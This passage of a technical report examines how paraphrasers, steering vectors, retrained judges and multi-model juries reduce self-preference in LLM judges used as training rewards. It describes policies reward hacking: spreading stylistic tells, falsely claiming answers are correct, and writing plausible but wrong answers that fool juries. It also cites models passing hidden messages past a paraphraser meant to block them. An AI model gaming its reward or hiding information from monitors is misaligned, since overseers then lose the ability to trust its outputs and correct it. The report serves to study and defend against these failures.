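In the showerhead example, a paraphraser could change "tie" to "fasten" and turn a list into a paragraph, but it would still have to keep Claude's caution about the finish and Kimi's optional scrub with a toothbrush. If a judge favours the cautions its own model family tends to add, rewording them won't remove that advantage.

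Developers could compare outputs before and after rewriting to find which tells a particular paraphraser removes. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) uses a similar comparison, translating each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature becomes less common after translation, the model had used it where another wording could express the same content. Such translation may still leave most tells in place, since it reduced the accuracy of Armstrong's classifier by only two points.

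### Surviving tells that judges reward

A classifier may succeed by using tells that a judge does not reward. Awuni and colleagues used an embedding model to measure the similarity between judges' and candidates' text. This similarity did not predict which answers the judges supported, although the probability that a judge assigned to an answer did. Their measure was too broad to isolate features such as lists or hedging, but the result shows that a real similarity between texts does not always affect a judge's choice.

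If judges favour text they find predictable, a paraphraser might help more than the classifier results suggest. How predictable a paraphrased output is depends heavily on the paraphraser's wording, so rewriting every output could bring the probabilities a judge assigns to them closer together, even if a classifier could still tell which model wrote the original. Awuni and colleagues did not paraphrase the answers, so this remains untested.

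Judges reward some features that can survive rewriting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges almost always preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the same 30 pairs, which suggests the formatting gave readers no clear advantage.

A judge can also reward unsupported claims. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained against a rubric-based judge learned to claim that its answers were correct. The researchers flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses for regrading because of such claims. A faithful paraphraser would probably keep a claim of correctness because it is part of the answer's meaning.

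If the judge's family used these features more than other families, both preferences would favour that family's outputs without the judge recognising those outputs, though neither preference is self-preference.

### What rewriting changes in training

In the earlier example, a tell with a bonus of 0.2 spread from 2% of outputs to 53%. If the tell is a phrase and rewriting removes 90% of its bonus, it reaches only about 3%. A structural tell, such as a closing checklist, still reaches 53% if rewriting leaves it intact.

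A policy may have both kinds of tell. Suppose the phrase and the checklist each appear in 2% of outputs at the start of training, never appear together, and earn the same bonus.

| Kind of output | Reference model | After training, no paraphraser | After training, with paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the phrase | 2% | 35% | 1% |
| Contains the checklist | 2% | 35% | 52% |
| Neither | 96% | 31% | 46% |

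The paraphraser nearly eliminates the phrase, but the checklist takes its place, which is the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

These figures assume that the reduced bonus stays small, but GRPO's normalisation can enlarge it again when a group's outputs are otherwise equally good. Random variation between rewrites has the opposite effect, because it adds to the spread of the scores. If this variation is independent of the original scores and has the same standard deviation, the advantages due to real differences shrink by about 29% on average. The policy then learns more slowly from both bias and quality.

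The policy could also learn to rely on habits that a paraphraser has to preserve. Modarres and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep every name, number and example, so an example the policy often uses would survive, though its usual adjectives might not.

### Errors, lost quality and the paraphraser's style

Paraphrasers sometimes change the meaning of an answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword 400 responses, aiming to preserve their meaning. A second model flagged nine of the rewrites, or 2.25%, as possibly invalid. At that rate, a training step with 256 outputs would include about six of these. The researchers also checked 40 rewrites by hand and found one invalid, for a prompt that required a unique answer, such as the name of a particular country. Rewording a correct answer to such a prompt can make it wrong, and the policy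 then receives a low score for a good output.

Even an accurate paraphrase can hide differences in quality. If one answer explains a procedure clearly and another clumsily, the paraphraser may make both equally clear. The judge would then give them similar scores, so training would do little to encourage clear writing. For a poem or a slogan, rewriting could remove most of what the judge is supposed to assess.

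The user normally reads the policy's original response y, while the judge scores the paraphrase P(y), so the policy can also be rewarded for the paraphraser's repairs. Its own prose could deteriorate without lowering the reward, as long as the paraphraser could still understand it. Paraphrasing does discourage completely unintelligible text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this argument about a model's written reasoning, where a paraphraser that can't follow the text may lose its meaning and so hurt the model's performance.

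A paraphraser also adds traits of its own. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a method for detecting AI-generated text became less accurate when the researchers paraphrased the human texts as well as the AI texts. The paper suggests that AI paraphrasing can imitate the signal the method detects. These traits may be weaker than in text a model writes freely, since Modarres and colleagues found it much harder to identify a model from its rewriting of a supplied passage.

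GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a constant bonus for the paraphraser's style would not affect training. But the paraphraser might leave more of its style on some outputs than on others. If the paraphraser came from the judge's family, the policy could then earn higher scores by writing text that the paraphraser turns into prose especially familiar to the judge. A paraphraser from another family would reduce this risk. If a pairwise judge compares each output with a fixed reference answer, the developer would have to paraphrase the reference too, or only the policy's outputs would carry the paraphraser's style.

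### Evidence from training against a paraphraser

No published run appears to have placed a paraphraser between a policy and its judge. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* cites the closest evidence, in which two language models learned to pass hidden information to each other even though a paraphraser rewrote their messages to prevent it. Optimisation can therefore find features that survive a particular paraphraser. But those models were rewarded for communicating, whereas a policy trained against a judge would benefit only from features that the judge already favours.

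The same paper suggests training a model with one paraphraser and deploying it with a very different one, in the hope that any hidden code would then fail. A judge's reward matters during training, so a developer would have to switch paraphrasers between training steps instead. This would make it harder for the policy to exploit one paraphraser's quirks, but it could still exploit features that every faithful paraphraser keeps, such as an answer's opinions and examples.

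Another approach is to train the judge to ignore wording, so that it no longer needs a paraphraser during reinforcement learning. *reWordBench* (2025) does this for reward models by adding a term to the usual training loss:

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

RM is the reward model's score, s is the target score, ỹ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the model to predict the target, and the second penalises it for scoring the paraphrase differently. Reward models trained this way became more robust to kinds of change that were not in their training data. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores the policy's own text, so there is no paraphraser to add errors or style. However, the second term only discourages the reward model from responding to features that paraphrasing changes, so the model can still favour opinions, examples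 or layouts that paraphrasing preserves.

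## Training against a steered or retrained judge

Steering and retraining change the judge, whereas a paraphraser changes the text before the judge reads it. A steered or retrained judge therefore receives the policy's original wording, layout and errors, and the developer avoids the loss of quality that paraphrasing can cause.

### How steering works

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some traits of a model's behaviour correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. To steer a judge away from self-preference, a developer would:

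1. Collect cases in which the judge shows the bias and similar cases in which it does not.
2. Run the judge on both and record its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average for the biased cases from the average for the unbiased ones, which gives a direction v.
4. Add a multiple of v at that layer whenever the judge reads a new comparison.

The last step follows the formula

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the judge would normally produce, h′ is the activation that goes on to the next layer, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the judge towards the bias. Steering doesn't change the judge's weights. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) used such a vector to control whether a model claimed to have written a text.

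The vector's effect on training depends on where the developer adds it. Many reward models calculate the score from the final activation h as r = wᵀh + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αv to h shifts every score by the same amount, αwᵀv, so it would not change what the policy learns under GRPO. Adding the same vector at an earlier layer can change some scores more than others, because the later layers are not linear. A developer can also remove the part of h that lies along v. That part differs between outputs, so removing it can change which outputs the judge prefers.

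### Steering a judge of news summaries

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested steering directly against self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Llama then chose between the two summaries. Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also voted, and their majority served as the reference verdict. After dropping comparisons that changed with the order of the summaries, Barzdukas and colleagues sorted the rest into three groups:

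- **Illegitimate self-preference:** Llama chose its own summary, but the majority preferred GPT-3.5's.
- **Legitimate self-preference:** Llama and the majority both chose Llama's summary.
- **Unbiased agreement:** Llama and the majority both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

Ideal steering would change every verdict in the first group and none in the other two.

They built vectors in two ways. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the averaging method described above. The other method learns v by gradient descent, minimising

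−log P(Y₊) − log(1 − P(Y₋))

where Y₊ is the verdict for GPT-3.5's summary and Y₋ is the verdict for Llama's own. They made versions for prompts that labelled the judge's own summary and for prompts that did not.

The comparison methods were a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference and fine-tuning the judge with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes a model's weights to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

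| Intervention | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| DPO | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| Optimised vector, labels shown | 23 | 83 | 78 |
| CAA vector, labels shown | 97 | 20 | 93 |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97 | 50 | 47 |
| CAA vector, no labels | 97 | 23 | 87 |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the illegitimate verdicts, about twice as many as DPO. But the CAA vectors also changed about 90% of the legitimate ones. The CAA vectors had much less effect on unbiased agreement, where Llama had already chosen GPT-3.5's summary. Vectors that pushed Llama towards the other model's summary regardless of quality would produce this pattern. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation.

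The warning prompt's results are hard to explain. Llama starts by choosing its own summary in both self-preference groups, yet the warning supposedly changed every verdict in the legitimate group and none in the illegitimate group. The last two figures in the prompt's row may be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, although Barzdukas and colleagues label them as changes. The optimised vector with labels shows a similar pattern.

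The reference verdicts are also uncertain. People who checked 283 of them agreed with 80.2% overall but with only 43.8% of those in the illegitimate group, so many of the verdicts that steering "corrected" may not have been wrong.

These agreement rates imply that illegitimate cases made up between 11% and 22% of the verdicts checked. If they made up 20% of all cases and the other two groups 40% each, the original judge would be right 80% of the time by the reference verdicts. The CAA vector without labels would reduce this to 55% and the optimised vector without labels to 61%, while DPO would raise it to 82%. This comparison overstates the original judge's accuracy, because the three groups leave out cases in which Llama wrongly chose GPT-3.5's summary. It may also overstate DPO's accuracy, because Barzdukas and colleagues ran DPO training on all the examples in the three groups.

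With the same mix, the CAA-steered judge would choose its own summary 13% of the time when that summary was better and 16% when it was worse. If the judge treated a policy's outputs like its own, these verdicts would give the policy almost no training signal about quality.

### Asking for five comparisons instead of one

Yang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions rather than its activations. Their measure of bias uses matched pairs of answers, like the showerhead pair, whose average scores differ by no more than 0.25 points:

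self-preference = PIR − Null-PIR

PIR, the probabilistic inclination ratio, is how often the judge chooses its own answer in both orders. Null-PIR is how often it chooses a preselected answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat had a PIR of 0.741 and a Null-PIR of 0.434, and the difference gives a self-preference of 0.307.

Of the 20 models tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, with a score of −0.229. A vector that pushed these nine judges further towards other models' answers would increase their bias.

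The mitigation prompt tells the judge to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. Yang and colleagues tried it on four judges with high self-preference. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, mostly because LongCat's fell by 69.9%. The average drop for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. The judges still identified clearly better answers about as well as before. However, the prompt tells the judge to output only one letter, so nobody can check whether it made the five comparisons or counted the votes.

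Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the original measure also does not separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for its model family. It therefore cannot show how large a bonus a different model from that family would receive in training.

### What a policy could still exploit

In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 spreads a tell from 2% of outputs to 53%. LongCat's 70% reduction would lower the bonus to 0.06, and the tell would reach only about 6%. With the average reduction of 31.5%, it would reach 24%. These estimates assume that the bonus falls by the same proportion as measured self-preference, which may not hold for a real judge.

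Steering can leave part of a tell's bonus in place because the tell may affect the judge in more than one way. Suppose adding the tell shifts the judge's final activation by d, and the judge's score is a linear function of that activation with weights w. The tell's bonus is then wᵀd. If the part of d along the steered direction contributes 0.14 to the bonus and the rest contributes 0.06, removing the part along that direction still leaves a bonus of 0.06.

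A second tell may lie mostly outside the steered direction. Suppose it also starts in 2% of outputs, appears independently of the first and earns the same bonus. If steering reduces only the first tell's bonus, the second can still reach 53%, like the independent features in the discussion of Lamparth and colleagues' theory.

The examples used to derive the vector partly determine which tells it covers. Barzdukas and colleagues used one-sentence summaries of no more than 30 words, which have no headings, bulleted lists or closing checklists, so the examples contained no information about those tells. A policy that writes long answers could still use them.

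In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how much a correction depends on its examples. They reduced a reward model's preference for markdown using pairs of answers with the same words but different formatting. With 500 pairs, the model became 9.2 points more accurate on comparisons between a formatted wrong answer and a plain correct one, but with 50 pairs it gained only 0.8 points. They had to create separate pairs to reduce a preference for politeness.

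Some biases may resist this kind of correction even with good examples. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models favour the styles of particular models. They divide reward-model failures into those that linear interventions can reduce and those that resist them. Their correction targets the simpler biases, such as the length bias that Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested.

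### New biases from steering

Steering can also turn a preference into its opposite. Sun, Yu and colleagues tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text from the activations of six reward models. In the benchmark's easy comparisons, the correct answer has the better formatting. In the hard ones, the wrong answer does. The results for one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, show what happened:

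| Method | Easy accuracy (%) | Normal accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| Switching off selected features | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

After the subtraction, the model chose the plainer answer in about 80% of both easy and hard comparisons. A developer who tested only the hard comparisons would have seen a gain of 34 points. But a policy trained against this model would learn to avoid formatting even where it helped the reader. The model also became worse at comparing answers with the same formatting, as its normal accuracy shows. Across the six models, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, where chance is 50%.

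The method in the last row is more precise. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sun, Yu and colleagues switched off the ten features most closely linked to markdown. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across the six models, while easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and normal accuracy by 1.0.

The preference for markdown was still substantial. The average gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from about 42 points to 29.5, so a policy could probably still raise its score by adding formatting. Sun, Yu and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

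### Could one direction cover every tell?

Steering would be much more useful if the judge rewarded tells only through one internal signal that the text is its own. A familiar phrase, a heading and a typical caution might all strengthen that signal. In that case, weakening the signal would reduce the bonus for every tell, including tells missing from the examples.

The two-tell example shows how much this would matter:

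| Share of outputs after training | No steering | Steering affects only the first tell | Both tells use one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tell | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Second tell | 53% | 53% | 6% |
| At least one tell | 78% | 56% | 12% |

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found some evidence for a shared signal. Llama-3.1-70B read one-sentence summaries and said whether it had written them. Without steering, it gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Steering it along a single direction linked to its uncertainty about the next token could make it claim or reject almost any summary. At one extreme, the probability rose to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, and at the other it fell to about 0.05.

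Other results from the same experiments suggest that the model uses several signals to recognise its own writing. When G. steered only the tokens of the summary, the model became less likely to recognise its writing whichever way the vector pointed. Most of the effect came from steering the text before the summary. No single direction that G. measured had a correlation above about 0.6 with the model's claims of authorship, which G. takes as evidence that the signals are multiple and overlapping. The model also rejected famous passages as its own even when it found them very predictable, so familiarity alone cannot explain its answers.

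G. measured claims of authorship, not preferences. A judge could stop identifying a text as its own and still reward the headings or opinions that had made the text recognisable.

If each tell needs its own vector, combining the vectors may be difficult. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models as the models wrote summaries and emails. Every method they tested for combining vectors became much less effective as they added more traits. Vectors could also lose strength when moved from the original examples to a new writing task. The study did not test judges, but a developer who wanted to suppress many tells at once could face both problems.

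A static experiment could help show whether the judge's self-preference relies on one shared signal or several. The developer would add one tell at a time to otherwise identical answers, measure how much each raised the judge's score, then derive the steering vector from some of the tells and test it on the others. If steering reduced the bonus for the unseen tells by a similar percentage, that would support a shared signal. If it reduced the bonus only for the tells used to derive the vector, the developer would need broader examples or more vectors. Testing the steered judge on pairs of right and wrong answers would show whether it could still recognise quality.

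The developer would then have to repeat the test on outputs from late in training, when the policy may have learned tells that nobody listed. The developer could also use the same direction as an activation probe to monitor the run.

### Retraining the judge

Retraining can change how a judge responds to combinations of features, which a single steering vector may not capture. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), for example, adds misleading cues to pairs of answers and checks that the cues don't change which answer is better. It fine-tunes the judge on a teacher model's reasoning, then uses GRPO to reward the judge for choosing the better answer despite the cues.

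For self-preference, those cues would be the features that mark text as coming from the judge's model family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's post-training data can help reduce its self-preference, which gives some reason to expect retraining to work. In *Breaking the Mirror*, DPO changed far fewer sound verdicts than the steering vectors did, which is also encouraging. But it left half of the illegitimate verdicts in place, and a judge retrained on one set of cues might still reward others.

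### Training runs with altered reward models

No published run appears to have trained a policy against a judge that someone had steered or retrained to reduce self-preference. The closest experiment is by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, who edited reward models to reduce biases such as those towards length, confidence and sycophancy. They changed only the weights w that turn the final activation into a score:

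w′ = w − λ(wᵀC / CᵀC)C

C is the direction in which activations vary with a chosen trait, and λ sets the strength of the edit. When λ is 1, changing the activation along C no longer affects the score. The chosen λ changes the scores as much as possible without losing more than a set amount of accuracy.

They then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against an edited 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and, for comparison, against the original. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the policies trained against the edited model as less sycophantic and less needlessly wordy, with similar overall quality. A correction to a reward model's weights can therefore keep some of its benefit when a policy trains against that model.

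Despite this result, the edited model may still have been easy to exploit. On a static test in which style conflicted with quality, its accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, so it still chose the wrong answer in about 44% of cases. The reported measures of quality, wordiness and sycophancy could also miss a new bias towards some other trait. To use the method against self-preference, a developer would have to add the model family's style to the list of traits and supply examples of it. Selecting the edits doesn't require labels for which answers are better, so a developer could repeat the selection on new outputs as the policy changed.

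*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports less success with three other designs meant to resist reward hacking. InfoRM limits the information a reward model uses, RRM changes how developers train it, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models. In PPO training, the share of biased outputs rose with all three, peaking at 100% with WARM, 67% with RRM, and 59% with InfoRM, but answer quality also improved more slowly with RRM and InfoRM.

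In these experiments, the reward models preferred biased responses that were also higher quality, which made it hard to discourage the bias without slowing improvement. A strong model's tells could cause the same problem if they often appear in its correct answers.

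## Training against a jury of several models

A developer who steers or retrains a judge still relies on one model, and its remaining biases directly affect the reward. A jury leaves each model unchanged and combines their verdicts, so one model's preference for its own text has less effect.

### Three voting rules

A jury can average its judges' scores, take a majority vote or accept an output only when every judge agrees. With numerical scores, using the lowest score is the equivalent of requiring unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) used unanimous juries to screen SQL code because they suit deployments where safety is the priority.

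*Replacing Judges with Juries* made the original case for the approach in 2024, using a jury of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The jury voted on whether factual answers were correct and averaged its scores when comparing chat models. Its ranking of the chat models correlated at 0.917 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone. The jury cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

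In static tests, the jury also reduced self-preference. On one set of questions, each model received its most generous marks, relative to human graders, from itself. The differences between the jury's marks and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge.

In training, the voting rule affects how much a policy can gain from a judge's bias. As an invented example, suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong answers, and a tell raises this to 60% for any judge that favours it. If the judges otherwise vote independently, the jury accepts wrong answers at these rates:

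| Voting rule | No tell | One judge favours the tell | All three favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (average share of votes) | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| Majority | 10% | 23% | 65% |
| Unanimous | 0.8% | 2.4% | 22% |

A jury that must be unanimous accepts the fewest wrong answers, but a tell that only one judge favours still triples the acceptance rate, as it would with that judge alone. GRPO gives a rare acceptance a large advantage, so a low acceptance rate does not by itself stop a tell from spreading. Majority voting amplifies a bias that all three judges share. The tell then raises the jury's acceptance rate from 10% to 65%, compared with 20% to 60% for a single judge.

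When the judges give numerical scores, using the lowest one often cancels a bonus from a judge in the policy's own family, because a generous judge seldom gives the lowest score. But if that judge is otherwise the strictest of the three, its score can still be the lowest with the bonus included, and the policy then receives the whole bonus.

### What averaging removes

In the earlier example, a tell with a bonus of 0.2 spread from 2% of outputs to 53%. If only one of three judges gives the bonus, the average bonus is about 0.067, and the tell reaches only about 7% of outputs. If two judges give it, the tell reaches 23%, and if all three do, it reaches 53%, as it did without the jury.

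A jury of several models is a suitable remedy for self-preference because judges from different model families favour different text. A developer can also leave the policy's own family off the jury, although the remaining judges may still share a distillation source with the policy.

The dilution is less reliable under GRPO. If the other two judges give every output in a group the same score, GRPO's normalisation restores the full effect of the bonus.

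Averaging the judges' scores doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, and some biases, such as the preference for markdown, are widespread. A jury can also make a shared bias more visible in the policy's outputs. In the earlier example, a tell was worth 0.2 and a confident tone 0.1. If only the judge from the policy's family rewards the tell but every judge rewards the tone, averaging over three judges cuts the tell's value to about 0.07 and leaves the tone's at 0.1, so the policy now gains more from the tone than from the tell.

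| Kind of output | Reference model | Trained against own-family judge | Trained against three-family jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the tell | 2% | 40% | 4% |
| Confident tone | 10% | 27% | 44% |
| Neither | 88% | 32% | 52% |

The jury nearly removes the tell, but the confident tone takes its place, and a static test of self-preference would show only the improvement.

### How often judges make the same mistake

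How much a jury helps therefore depends on how far its members' errors coincide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the jury's mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With uncorrelated errors, nine judges would cut the variance to a ninth. With perfectly correlated errors, they would not reduce it at all. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective size of the jury, the number of independent judges that would do as well:

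J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

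When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different families reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 between families. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the jury's effective size to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the difference in correlation between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.11, but the nine judges were still worth only two independent judges. Kohli measured only two same-family pairs, one from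 OpenAI and one from Meta.

Adding many more models hardly changes the result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 judges on the same kind of task and found an effective size of 1.97 to 2.23. They also compared the judges' answers with the full spread of human answers and measured what share of the variation in the judges' deviations remained after averaging. It was 34% to 44% on the three language tasks and 57% for a different panel that labelled toxic comments, compared with about 3% if the judges had been uncorrelated.

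A developer can do somewhat better by choosing judges that complement one another. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In all eight tests, some replacement raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the jury's diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the new ones ranked 15th or lower.

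Some of the shared errors may arise because both studies include many items on which people disagree, but Kohli still found an effective size of only 2.67 on the easiest items. Neither study had judges grade their own outputs, so the correlations measure shared mistakes rather than self-preference. Yue and Vance, whose five-judge vote still had a blind spot during training, found that judges also share overly harsh mistakes. At least two of three other judges rejected 76% to 88% of the correct answers that one judge had rejected.

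### Why disagreement is a poor warning sign

Developers sometimes treat disagreement among judges as a sign that a score is unreliable. Afrin and Shihab show what this misses by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own:

Variance of the jury's mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement depends only on u, which averaging reduces anyway. The shared part c stays in the reward and causes no disagreement.

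Collecting more scores from the same judges cannot reveal c, the error they share. If every judge overrates confident answers by half a point, the scores are the same as if confident answers were half a point better. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as a known answer.

Best-of-N selection then amplifies whatever error is left. With K answers to choose from, and apart from a constant for each prompt, the expected amount by which the jury overrates the winner is at most

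√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the jury's mean error if the errors are normally distributed. Afrin and Shihab prove the result for a wider class of errors with similarly thin tails. The constant does not affect which answer wins.

Replacing v with σ²/J_eff shows that a jury choosing from K answers has the same bound as one of its members choosing from K^(1/J_eff) answers. With an effective size of 2.18, picking the best of 16 answers with the jury is like picking the best of 3.6 with a single judge, and picking the best of 1,000 is like picking the best of 24. This is only an illustration, because Kohli measured errors in votes, not in scores. It still shows that a jury can considerably slow the exploitation of errors without removing the errors.

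The bound also assumes that the errors keep the same distribution as the search proceeds. Afrin and Shihab warn that the bound does not cover a policy whose changes during training break this assumption.

In their own test, five scoring models from three families chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The full jury picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated its choices less. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting the judges by their error correlations did not clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test had little power to detect differences between these ways of combining scores.

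Earlier work on reward models had reached a similar conclusion. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model fine-tuning, but that a policy could still exploit failures that all the members shared.

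### A policy trained against three families at once

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a jury in training. The experiment tests what a policy can still exploit when a jury judges it, but it doesn't test self-preference, because Zhou measured whether the policy's answers were correct and not whether a judge preferred its own text.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The model had to reply in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors that training could correct. A separate check, hidden from both the judge and the training algorithm, compared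 each final answer with the correct one.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% on average over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated and accuracy rose slightly, so the inflation came from the judge's reward rather than from DPO. The wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average, with clean structure but faulty arithmetic.

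Zhou then gave the same policy's wrong answers to judges not used in training. The table shows the run with the smallest effect on the jury.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Unanimous jury of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 44 | 55 |

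Over three runs, the unanimous jury's average rose from 44% to 65%. The policy had never trained against Gemma or Llama, so it had learned to write wrong answers that models in general rate as plausible, rather than to exploit weaknesses particular to those two.

The results do not clearly show that judges from the policy's own family were easier to fool. Acceptance rose more for the two larger Qwen judges than for Gemma or Llama, but Gemma started higher and had less room to rise. Its rate moved about two-thirds of the way from its starting point to 100%, slightly more than Qwen3-8B's. Llama was much harder to fool. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against Llama alone, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 40 points, compared with about 61 for the Qwen judge on the same 128 test problems.

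Zhou used the jury's unanimous approval as the training reward. The share of wrong answers the jury accepted rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the jury, rose from 56% to 85%.

Self-preference cannot explain the jury's 73%, because the unanimous rule required Llama and Gemma to accept each of those answers too. The policy therefore found errors that all three model families accepted, which a jury is supposed to prevent. The Qwen3-14B result is weaker evidence of a flaw common to all judges, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the jurors. A judge from a fourth family would have been a better test.

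After training, the jury still accepted fewer wrong answers than the single judge, which accepted 89% of them on the same test problems. But the jury's acceptance rate rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 24 for the single judge, so starting with a stricter judge did not slow the policy in learning to get wrong answers accepted. The judges were small by current standards, and Zhou used DPO, so a jury of frontier models under GRPO might give different results.

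In a second experiment, Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a method close to GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of problems. The four judges came from different developers: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Each judge's score was its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities. A single probability near zero lowers this reward sharply, so the reward works more like a unanimous vote than an ordinary average does.

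The policy's accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the jury's reward kept rising. Rentschler and Roberts found that the policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. The jury's reward was smoother than a single judge's, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

### Why a stricter vote does not solve the problem

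Zhou proves that no ordinary voting rule can escape a signal that every judge rewards. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Each judge is at least as likely to accept an answer when s is higher.
- For any given s, the judges vote independently.
- The voting rule is monotone, meaning that the jury never switches from accepting an answer to rejecting it because one more judge accepts it. It also accepts whenever all the judges do.

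Averaging with a cut-off, majority voting and unanimity all meet the last condition. If a policy raises s, every judge becomes at least as likely to accept, so the jury does too. The jury's chance of accepting can never be lower than the chance that all its members accept, which is the product of their separate chances. If each of these approaches 100%, their product does as well. For a jury of three equally lenient judges, the numbers are:

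| Each judge accepts | Majority accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 99% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 97% |

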